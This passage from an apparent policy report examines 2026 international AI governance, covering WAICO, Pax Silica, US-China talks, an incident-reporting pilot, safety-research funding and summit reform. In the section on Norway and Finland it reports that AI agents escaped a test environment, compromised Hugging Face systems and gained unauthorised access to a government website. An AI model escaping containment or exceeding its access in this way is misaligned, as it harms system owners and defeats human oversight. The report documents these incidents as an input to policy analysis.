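Li Qiang, China's premier, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026 in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia among them. Eight more countries, including Vietnam, Iran, Georgia and Tanzania, signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

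Tanner and colleagues also summarise a discussion on 23 July in which some specialists said that WAICO had no Western members and few African ones. They were right that it had no Western members, but MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* counts ten African countries among the first 29, and Sudan, Tanzania and Togo joined the following week.

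WAICO rests on a treaty, so its members will have firmer obligations than the signatories of a summit declaration. By 9 November it had 38 founding members, and China had become the first to ratify the treaty, according to the state news agency Xinhua's report *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (Cao and Sun, 2026). A foreign ministry spokesman said at the time that China would work to get the organisation running, with a focus on practical cooperation and capacity-building for developing countries.

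Joint research is a small part of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization's plan. National Business Daily's *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026) lists it with policy exchanges, technical cooperation and training as a way to build capacity. The organisation will also match countries that need AI technology with those that can supply it, and support the UN's role in governance. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a communications body of post-Soviet states, adds common technical standards and support for open-source software. None of these accounts specifies a research question for the joint work.

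The day after the signing, Xi Jinping offered developing countries 5,000 places on training courses and seminars over five years, AI application centres set up with six regional and political groupings, and help for 30 countries in using an AI system that warns of dangerous weather. Xi (2026), in *Full text*, announced neither a research programme nor a budget for WAICO. But his offers fitted what governments had asked for in the UN consultation much better than a safety laboratory would have.

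Xi also said that AI must remain under human control and that governments must take measures to "forestall loss of control". Rebecca Arcesati of the research institute MERICS, writing in the *Forum* of Stanford's DigiChina project, calls this Xi's first known reference to that risk in connection with AI. She leaves open whether the statement will lead to more technical safety research or only to tighter regulation. If China does fund more of this research, it could share it through WAICO, though WAICO's published aims mainly concern access and use.

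Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, a research firm, sees WAICO as a counterweight to Western-led bodies and a way to bring developing countries onto Chinese technology. She thinks the offer is attractive to governments that cannot afford American frontier models, but wants to see a broader range of members before she believes the organisation is gaining ground. Her comments suggest that one practical test of WAICO's research is whether its joint projects would work equally well with American or Brazilian models. A project that required Chinese models would be export promotion as well as a contribution to science.

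### The American coalition

The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, critical minerals and other things AI depends on. The State Department runs it, and its founding declaration is non-binding. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state in charge, calls it "an action platform, not another international bureaucracy", according to Prokerala's *US launches Pax Silica AI partnership* (2026).

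Ten partners, including Germany, the Netherlands, Argentina, Kazakhstan and the European Union, joined Pax Silica at its second summit, in Washington on 25 and 26 June 2026. Tanner and colleagues count 24 signatories in all, while Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, counts 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan. The totals depend partly on who qualifies as a member. Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate statement.

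The United States and 34 partners also signed a Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership, which favours regulation that promotes growth. In what appears to be the text of this statement, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the signatories plan joint research and development on energy infrastructure, critical minerals, skilled workforces and semiconductors. These are research priorities, and several signatories have the laboratories to pursue them, but the work would help countries build and power AI systems, not assess whether those systems are safe.

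An American agreement with Israel deals more directly with research on AI itself. In January the two governments launched a partnership on AI, research and critical technologies, which Jewish Virtual Library's *Joint Statement of the United States and Israel* (2026) describes as a cornerstone of Pax Silica. They said it would deepen and formalise existing collaboration, so any joint project would have to be compared with their scientists' earlier work to see whether it was new.

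American funding is easier to trace than China's. Washington committed $50 million in foreign assistance in June, according to IANS's *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026), which also mentions a training programme with Stanford University. On 1 July the State Department invited applications for three agreements, each worth between $1 million and $50 million, for a system to verify and speed up shipments of chips, minerals and AI equipment, beginning in Panama. It gave these shipments priority by redirecting money from an existing programme under the CHIPS Act, the American law that subsidises chip-making.

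In November ten members, including India and the United States, signed a further declaration in San Francisco and agreed to treat protecting technology supply chains as a shared task, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026), from the small news site Bureaucracy Times, reports a proposed fund of $250 million and a $50 million cargo project in Panama, and questions how the United States will finance them. The $50 million for Panama may well be the sum announced in June, so adding up all these figures would probably count some money twice.

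| | WAICO | Pax Silica |
|---|---|---|
| Leading country | China | United States |
| Legal form | Treaty that members must ratify | Non-binding declaration |
| Members | 29 at the signing in July; 38 by November | 24 signatories in June; 35 for the AI statement |
| Main aims | Access to AI, training, common standards | Secure supplies of chips, minerals and energy |
| Money or help announced | 5,000 training places and other aid from China | $50 million in June; $250 million fund proposed in November |
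| Research planned | Joint research as a form of capacity-building | Joint research on energy, minerals, skills and chips |

Bean acknowledges criticism that Pax Silica is unfocused, centres on the United States, and leaves out Canada and Mexico, but still considers it better placed than similar groups. Several of the specialists in July asked what it could offer without a public plan. They said many members wanted assurances that they would keep their access to American frontier models after the government's June order against Anthropic. Scientists in those countries would benefit far more from guaranteed research access than from faster customs checks.

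### Whether a country can join both

Kazakhstan belongs to both coalitions. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Pax Silica* that the State Department drafted a letter in August warning signatories of the AI statement that they could not also join China's framework. Kazakhstan is a potentially important source of critical minerals, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Expelling it to enforce the rule would therefore be awkward for the American government.

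China presents its own organisation, WAICO, as open. National Business Daily reports that members can cooperate freely with others. China gives up little by allowing this, because WAICO is new and needs members that already work with the United States. Only one more country became a founding member between the end of July and early November. The American warning may have discouraged some governments, but the most eager ones had probably already signed.

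The letter was a draft, and a non-binding coalition has few ways to punish anyone. Even so, a science ministry in a country that depends on American chips might avoid a Chinese-led research project to be safe, and there would be no public record of the decision.

### The talks between Trump and Xi

The two governments leading these coalitions were also talking to each other. In DigiChina's July forum, Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, wrote that a bilateral dialogue on AI was "still taking shape", and that safety might be one of the few subjects on which American and Chinese interests overlapped. After a summit in September, the United States announced the dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Axios in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. (The Trump administration calls all AI "super intelligence".)

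Donald Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary, but gave no details. Catherine Thorbecke wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front* that, in the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement.

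These accounts are compatible but leave much doubt about what the two men agreed. Xi had used almost the same words about human control in Shanghai in July, so the Chinese account may record a position he already held. Bessent's account is the most specific, but it rests on his word.

None of the three accounts mentions joint research, shared tests or money. An agreement on military decisions could still create a need for research, because each side would want a way to check that the other was keeping it. Scientists have no reliable way to prove that a person, and not a program, made a particular decision. Bucknall and colleagues thought verification was among the less difficult fields for rivals to work on together, though a method that required access to military systems would be much harder to share than one for civilian models.

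### Norway, Finland and Singapore's pilot

A third group of countries formed after several AI agents got out of control. One of OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, and another had gained unauthorised access to an Australian government website with health statistics. In September, during the UN General Assembly, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, called for control of frontier models. Lee (2026) reported in *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting* that more than 20 countries backed them.

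Norway and Finland then hosted a leaders' meeting by video on 28 October. It involved 22 countries, including Singapore, and the European Commission, according to AsiaOne. Neither the United States nor China seems to have taken part, although most frontier developers are based in one or the other.

The participants discussed cooperation on risk management, trust in the safety of frontier models, and common rules. Research was apparently not a separate topic. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, came closest to it when he proposed a pilot scheme for reporting incidents, modelled on aviation, where investigators also study near misses. He said that most of what people know about the safety of frontier models now comes from the developers. But businesses and governments that use the models also see serious failures, including some that no existing rule requires them to report.

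Interested countries would begin the pilot by agreeing on categories of incident and on what information to share. They would then find a secure way to collect and exchange reports, see what worked, and decide whether to build something larger. They could start from the OECD's existing classification of AI incidents and the definitions that California and New York have coordinated.

Suppose a hospital's AI agent orders ten times the normal dose of a drug and a nurse cancels the order. Nobody is hurt, and the hospital may tell no one. If hospitals in four countries report similar errors with the same model, researchers have good reason to look for a common cause, and the developer has good reason to help. Today each hospital would probably treat its case as a local mistake.

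Incident reports alone would not show how common a problem is. If one country reports 40 incidents and another 10, the first may have worse systems, four times as many agents in use, or hospitals that report more conscientiously. Researchers would need usage figures to distinguish these explanations, and companies hold most of them. A pilot that collected even rough usage figures would be much more valuable for research than one that collected only reports, though companies would be less willing to join it.

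Singapore has made similar proposals elsewhere. Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state, told a forum on relations with China in September that countries should agree on how to evaluate models and on when a dangerous capability requires extra safeguards. CNA reported that Singapore's foreign minister raised the possibility of a new international institution at the UN. The pilot is the most practical of these proposals because a few countries can start it without waiting for others. It is also the only one with clear first steps, but nobody has yet announced which countries will take part or who will pay.

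### Willing states and blocs

Supporters of having several forums argue that willing states should not have to wait for reluctant ones. Wong told the October meeting that small groups from different regions should lead on particular tools and build on existing work. One speaker at the July discussion compared the UN's role in coordinating other bodies' existing work to that of an orchestra conductor. Joint tests by the small network of safety institutes support this argument.

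Other specialists at the same discussion feared that Pax Silica and WAICO together would encourage people to see AI governance as a contest between two sides. They also thought the United States and China might adopt different standards for AI agents. If laboratories in Jakarta then tested agents by a Chinese standard and laboratories in Tokyo by an American one, neither could easily check the other's results, and developers would have to meet both standards.

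The coalitions have so far split very little of the existing research on AI's risks, because they do hardly any such research themselves. They compete over training, chips, minerals and standards. Their members can also work on AI safety outside their coalition. Singapore has belonged to the American coalition since its launch, yet it backed the Finnish and Norwegian call for control of frontier models. Helberg, by contrast, says that governments should not approach AI mainly "through the lens of restriction". Singapore also brings Chinese and American scientists together for its own meetings on safety research.

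Having many forums is therefore less of a problem than barring countries from joining more than one. A rule like the one in the American draft letter would put the most pressure on countries such as Kazakhstan and Singapore, which can pass methods and results between the two sides. Poorer governments face another difficulty, because the same official may have to cover the UN Dialogue, two coalitions and the Geneva summit.

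Small groups also cannot replace the two largest AI powers on questions that require frontier models. Norway and Finland can organise incident reports from users, but they cannot order an American or Chinese company to open its records. The specialists in July doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much unless the United States and China first cooperated on something specific, such as how to respond to incidents involving open-weight models. That would be a sensible subject for the new bilateral dialogue, because scientists in both countries could study the same failure without either government revealing its best systems.

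## What the cases share, where they differ and whether research followed

In this table's last column, 1 means an agreed list of priorities, 2 means government endorsement, 3 means committed money, and 4 means research that countries did jointly or divided between them.

| Case | Who controlled the agenda | Who was admitted | How scientific advice entered | Stages reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Versailles programme, 1982 | France, then seven governments by consensus | G7 and European Commission | Governments' own science advisers | 1 and 2; 3 through national budgets; 4 clearly only in materials |
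| Global Partnership on AI, 2020 | Expert groups, with general direction from ministers | Countries that accepted the OECD's principles | Unpaid experts, many chosen by governments | 1; 2 in general terms; 3 and 4 for modest studies |
| G7 academies' statements, 2018–2026 | Host academy, close to the summit's themes | The G7 countries' academies | Text handed to the host government | Part of 1 |
| Bletchley, 2023 | United Kingdom | 28 countries, the EU, companies, some researchers | Official events and roundtables | 2, without a list |
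| International AI Safety Report, from 2024 | Its chair | Writers he chose; advisers nominated by governments | The text is itself the advice | Part of 1 |
| Seoul and the institutes' network, 2024 | South Korea and the United Kingdom, then the institutes | Ten network members | Institutes' own staff | All four, on a small scale |
| Paris, 2025 | France, with India | Over 100 countries | Working groups; the scientists' conference came too late | 2 for data on jobs and energy; pledges towards 3 |
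| Singapore, 2025 and 2026 | Singapore and a committee of scientists | Over 100 researchers, company staff and officials | Scientists wrote the text | 1, unranked |
| New Delhi, 2026 | India | Over 80 delegations | Science working group; the symposium came too late | Very little of 1 or 2 |
| UN panel and Global Dialogue, 2026 | General Assembly | All UN members | Panel presented its findings | Part of 1 |
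| WAICO and Pax Silica, 2026 | China; the United States | Countries that signed | No published route | 2 at most, and not for AI safety |

The materials project and the network of institutes went furthest in turning priorities into research. Both worked on testing methods and relied mainly on staff whom governments already employed. Both also had fairly few members, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the G7 academies are a smaller group than the network and nobody has traced any research to their statements on AI. Having staff who can start work soon seems to matter more than having few members.

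It is harder to say whether large meetings are bad for research. The Paris and New Delhi summits may have produced little because so many governments had to agree, or because their hosts mainly wanted something other than research. Velasco and colleagues observe that each summit's focus has largely followed the host's national priorities.

The first two stages also tended to happen at different meetings, with the endorsement at Bletchley and the list in Singapore. Almost nobody ranked the research subjects, because that would have meant telling some government or scientist that their subject was the lowest priority.

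### Two games

Two simple games help explain why some priorities are easier to coordinate than others. In the first, Japan and Canada each have a fixed budget that will pay for one study of AI agents. The two questions to answer are whether agents leak private data and whether hidden instructions can hijack them. Each country gains 10 points for every question answered, whoever does the work.

| | Canada studies leaks | Canada studies hijacking |
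|---|---|---|
| **Japan studies leaks** | 10 each | 20 each |
| **Japan studies hijacking** | 20 each | 10 each |

If each picks a question at random, they duplicate each other half the time and gain 15 on average. If Japan announces that it will study leaks, Canada does best by choosing hijacking. Japan then has good reason to keep its word, because switching would cut its gain from 20 to 10. An announcement is enough, without a treaty or a penalty, and it can be made at a summit or by email.

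The game becomes harder if one question has more prestige. Suppose studying leaks brings a country an extra 12 because ministers and journals care about the subject. If both countries study leaks, each gains 22, and a country that switched to hijacking would get only 20. So neither switches and nobody studies hijacking, although splitting the work would give them 52 in total instead of 44.

Duplication is also less wasteful in practice than in this game. Because several safety institutes had run the same tests, they found errors in them.

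The second game is about research that needs new money, such as a large study of why models behave differently in tests. Funding a study costs a country 10. The results are public, so each study benefits each country by 6.

| | Canada funds | Canada does not fund |
|---|---|---|
| **Japan funds** | 2 each | Japan −4, Canada 6 |
| **Japan does not fund** | Japan 6, Canada −4 | 0 each |

Whatever Canada does, Japan is better off by 4 if it keeps its money, and the same is true of Canada. They will probably both end up with 0, although both would prefer 2. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A declaration in which both promise to pay does not solve it, because it changes none of the numbers in the table.

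A conditional contract does change them. If each country's payment is due only after the other has committed its share, neither can end up as the sole funder, and the choice is between 2 and 0. Repetition can also help. Suppose the partners renew the programme every year but end it for good if one of them cheats. A country that cheats gains 4 in the first year and loses 2 in every later year, so it is worse off by the third year after cheating. But this works only if somebody checks who has paid, and a minister who expects to leave office soon may not care about the later losses.

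The institutes' joint tests resembled the first game because their members mostly used existing staff and budgets. The research hubs that the G7 academies proposed in 2024 were closer to the second. Some projects avoid the problem because a country gains more from its own research than it spends, for example by training scientists who stay. In both games, neither country minds the other's gain, but the United States and China often do, which is why areas of mutual interest matter so much between them.

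### Safety papers and public money

If the summits changed what researchers study, the change might appear in their papers. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, an analysis posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, used a language model to review the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers accepted at three leading machine learning conferences since 2019. The share of papers about AI safety rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, though the 2026 figure covers only two of the three conferences.

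The share grew especially quickly between 2023 and 2024, but the Bletchley summit may not be the reason. ChatGPT had appeared a year earlier and given far more researchers a reason to worry and something to study. Papers also take months to write and review, so much of the work behind the 2024 figure must have begun before the summit.

Most of the growth came from outside the organisations that specialise in safety. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to one of the organisations or funders in the analysis, compared with 150 of 954 in 2026. This pattern is consistent with a general rise in interest, but new public grants might also produce it, and the data cannot separate the two.

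The papers are spread unevenly across subjects, somewhat as in the version of the first game that has a prestigious question. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, accounts for 657 of the 2,328 safety papers. Only nine are about control, methods for limiting the damage an untrustworthy model can do, and three are about biological risk. This is partly because researchers on the last two subjects often publish elsewhere or not at all.

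A broader count gives a much lower share. Safety made up only about 2% of AI research between 2018 and 2023, according to *Still a drop in the bucket* by the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a Georgetown University project that tracks research. The number of safety articles nevertheless grew by 312% in those years. The two percentages don't conflict, because although ETO defines safety more broadly than the conference analysis does, it measures safety as a share of all AI articles, not just papers at the top conferences.

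ETO's *AI safety*, which covers 2019 to 2024, also counts articles by country. Safety articles with an American author grew by 66%, a British author by 119%, a Chinese author by 365% and an Indian author by 1,481%. If summits had driven the growth, we might expect Britain to be ahead of India, which did not host one until 2026. However, India started from a very low base and the data end about a year after Bletchley, so this is only weak evidence that summits did not drive the growth.

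Funding would be a better measure than papers, but no government is known to publish safety's share of its AI research budget over time, so it is unclear whether that share rose after 2023. To find out, an agency would have to label its grants by subject, including those it made before the summits. Even then, an increase might come from a new minister, or from officials relabelling existing reliability research as safety, rather than from the summits.

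The conference analysis found that 120 safety papers credited Open Philanthropy, an American funder now called Coefficient Giving, in their acknowledgements, while ten credited the next philanthropic funder. These counts don't measure how much money each funder gave, but one private donor has clearly had a large part in the field's growth.

### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project, a fund led by the UK AI Security Institute, is the clearest case of several governments paying for AI safety research together. Alignment research aims to make AI systems do what people intend. The fund opened in July 2025 with just over £15 million and had grown to £27 million by February 2026, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

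The coalition includes public bodies from Britain, Canada and Australia, four companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services) and several philanthropic and private investors. More than 800 applications came from 42 countries. Reviewers shortlisted 101 and funded 60, at an average of about £450,000 each. Among the funded projects, economists at Yale, MIT and elsewhere are applying the theory of incentives to the control of AI systems, and a Stanford team is trying to make model training more predictable.

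One grant went to LawZero, a non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded, and the same British institute provides the secretariat for his Safety Report. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the proposals, and the project may well deserve the money. But the field is small and its leading figures each hold several roles, so funders should explain publicly how they handle such connections.

The partners fund some projects separately instead of pooling all their money. According to the Canadian AI institute Amii (2026), a Canadian research programme is funding two of the institute's projects, whose leaders are among four Canadian researchers the coalition chose. A partner that spends its share at home gets something for its money whatever the others do, which makes the second game easier to solve. But good applicants in countries whose governments do not contribute have to compete for a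 smaller part of the total.

The sum, about $36 million, is large for this field but small by most other standards. It is less than OpenAI spent on research and development in an average day in 2025. It is about the same as a single grant to Redwood Research, the safety non-profit that investigated OpenAI's escaped agents (Stan, 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*).

Ministers announced the grants on 20 February 2026, as the New Delhi summit was ending, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The summit can't have caused them, because the fund had been running since the previous July. It is more plausible that Bletchley led to them indirectly. Britain set up its institute around the time of that summit, the institute created the fund, and the Canadian and Australian institutes, which belong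 to the same network, joined the fund. But Britain's well-funded AI taskforce predated Bletchley and might have become a funder anyway.

Whether the money will continue is unclear. In February the UK AI Security Institute expected to take applications for a second round that summer. On the fund's page, *The Alignment Project*, the institute now describes a similar programme in 2026 as "unlikely", though it expects to offer other academic grants. This uncertainty makes it hard for university groups to hire people for a long project.

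### Co-authorship between the United States and China

Joint papers are a rough guide to whether scientists in rival countries still work together. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) reports that the share of machine learning papers with authors from more than one country fell between 2020 and 2024, and links the fall to a decline in collaboration between China and the United States. It also cites earlier Stanford figures, in which joint American and Chinese publications on AI roughly quadrupled between 2010 and 2021 but grew by only 2.1% in 2021.

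*Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (2026) reports that between 2017 and 2021 the United States had significant research links with 46 countries and China with 17, mainly neighbours and allies. The separate groupings of 2026 therefore follow a division already visible in the research.

Shares of joint papers can mislead here because China's output has grown so much. According to *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025), China's share of the world's AI publications rose from 4.90% in 2000 to 35.91% in 2025, while the United States' share fell from 27.56% to 12.01%. Suppose Chinese researchers publish 1,000 papers in one year, 100 of them with Americans, and later publish 2,000, again with 100 joint papers. The joint share has halved, although the number of joint papers is the same.

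These figures are weak evidence about the summits' effect, because the decline began before the first one, and the pandemic, visa rules and American export controls could all have contributed. The decline might also have been steeper without the summits. The figures cover machine learning in general, so joint work on safety could have increased while the total fell.

### Compliance with promises

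The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto has published yearly scores for how well members keep their summit promises since 1996. For the 2025 summit in Kananaskis, its volunteers selected 20 of 148 commitments and found average compliance of 80% (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026, *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report*). Members score 100% for full compliance, 50% for partial compliance and 0% for none, so the average is not the share of promises fully kept.

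Kirton (2026), in *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance*, puts compliance with the 2025 promises on AI, quantum and digital technology at 91%. This is the average for six of the 20 commitments, only two of which mention AI. One is about helping small businesses adopt it, and the other is about using it in energy systems. Kirton's figure for earlier and later summits together is 74%. It is based on 22 commitments and is slightly below the 78% average for all subjects, according to *G7 France*, a collection of articles for the Évian summit.

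None of the 20 promises was to do research on AI. The closest was to promote investment in quantum research and development, and every member scored 100% on it. But the group's coding manual defines "promote" as supporting or renewing old efforts or creating new ones, and adds that "it should not have to be a new initiative". A government that was already funding quantum research could probably get full marks without changing anything.

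The scoring can be generous in other ways. Canada received full marks for developing skills in the quantum sector. The first evidence van Nieuwstadt and Goheen list is a grant of about 656,000 Canadian dollars to improve workplaces for women with episodic disabilities. The project has no obvious connection with quantum technology.

These scores measure whether governments acted in line with a promise, not whether the promise caused them to act. South Korea and Australia, which are outside the G7, may have done much the same.

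The best-studied promises from the AI summits are those companies made in Seoul. Twenty companies eventually signed, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of them, including all three Chinese signatories, had not published the safety framework they had promised. Some that kept the promise had little left to do. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted such frameworks, and the Seoul text drew on them.

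*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored sixteen companies on how well they kept their promises. The six that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, and the other ten averaged 41%. The forum publishes advice on putting such promises into practice, which may have helped its members. But companies that join a safety forum were probably keener to keep such promises to begin with.

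Governments' own promises on research have had less scrutiny, as Hickok and colleagues complained. The Partnership on AI has pledged to track past and future summit commitments. This tracking would be valuable, but the Partnership's members include companies whose promises it would have to judge.

In August 2026, the World Internet Conference assessed how well 24 countries were prepared for the risks of frontier AI. Most were stronger on institutions than on technical safety and evaluation, and fewer than 30% had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. This is consistent with summits being better at creating offices than research. However, there are no comparable figures from before Bletchley, so the assessment can't show whether the summits improved anything.

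### Proposals to reform the series

Velasco and colleagues published the most detailed plan for changing the AI summits in February 2025, a week before the Paris meeting. The group included Robert Trager of Oxford, Bengio, two employees of Google DeepMind and a former adviser who had led the British government's work on Bletchley. They found that the summits still relied on informal structures and the host's preferred agenda. In July 2026 a smaller group, including Trager and Bengio, again argued for changing the summits.

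Their main idea is to divide each summit into two tracks. Track 1 would cover the governance of advanced AI. It would consist of a core group of countries, and the leading companies would take part, perhaps as observers. Track 2 would cover uses of AI in the public interest and be open to a wider group. In 2025 Velasco and colleagues named 15 countries and the European Union as possible members of Track 1, including the United States, China, India, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates.

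This would help research because the core group would include most of the countries with frontier developers and large research budgets. A paragraph on safety research would also be less likely to disappear in a negotiation about jobs, culture and energy, as it did in Paris. But the United States and China would both still take part, and a text that satisfies them could be as vague with 16 signatories as with 90.

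The choice of members is the plan's biggest weakness. The plan acknowledges that a core group could seem elitist, but its list is narrower than it needs to be. It includes no African or Latin American country, although Kenya belongs to the network of safety institutes. It also omits Switzerland, so the Geneva summit would break the proposed rule that only Track 1 countries can host. Hosting is meant to rotate between regions, but no country in Africa or Latin America would be eligible.

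Another problem with the two-track plan is that most poorer countries would discuss AI's benefits while richer ones dealt with its dangers. Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda* (2026) welcomes the New Delhi meeting for treating AI as "a development pathway" and not only as a source of risk. But East Africans also have as much reason as anyone to take part in the safety discussion, because the institutes' joint tests found weak safeguards in Kiswahili. A better rule might be to admit any country that commits staff or money to the joint work, whatever its size. This would keep the group fairly small and reward the contributions that the second game discourages.

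The second proposal is a small permanent secretariat that would work alongside each host's own staff. It would need funding and an institution to house it. The OECD is the obvious candidate, but China is not a member. Velasco and colleagues also concede that too much structure might put off leaders, who have given the summits their time partly because a host can shape the meeting to suit itself.

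These are good reasons to keep the team small, but not to do without one. A few officials could keep a public register of research promises, recording the date and size of each budget decision and whether the money was new. In the second game, partners have to know who has paid before deciding whether to continue. Governments now have to search through other countries' budgets to find this out.

The plan would also have three successive hosts agree on a shared agenda. This would help a scientist planning a three-year study know what governments will want to discuss when it ends. But a fixed agenda could become outdated, or the largest of the three countries could dominate it.

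The most useful proposal for research is probably to hold technical meetings between the yearly summits, where the core countries would review new evidence and prepare material for the leaders. Scientific advice has usually arrived after the sherpas had settled most of the text, and a meeting about six months before the summit would fix that. It would also let Chinese officials discuss testing with their American and British counterparts, since China is not a member of the network of institutes.

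Velasco and colleagues acknowledge that such meetings could create two classes of country and would be more work to organise. They would also overlap with the network's own meetings, and small delegations already struggle to cover the existing calendar. Holding them alongside a network meeting would reduce the burden, if the network's members accepted Chinese guests for a day. To be in time for Geneva, the first meeting would have to take place very early in 2027.

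None of the proposals includes a research fund. They would make it easier for countries to divide up questions they can already afford to study and to see who has broken a promise, but new research would still depend on whoever was willing to pay for it. Governments could also make conditional pledges, for example £5 million that falls due once three other countries have each committed the same amount. Participants at a technical meeting could choose the research question, and a small secretariat could confirm that the money had arrived.
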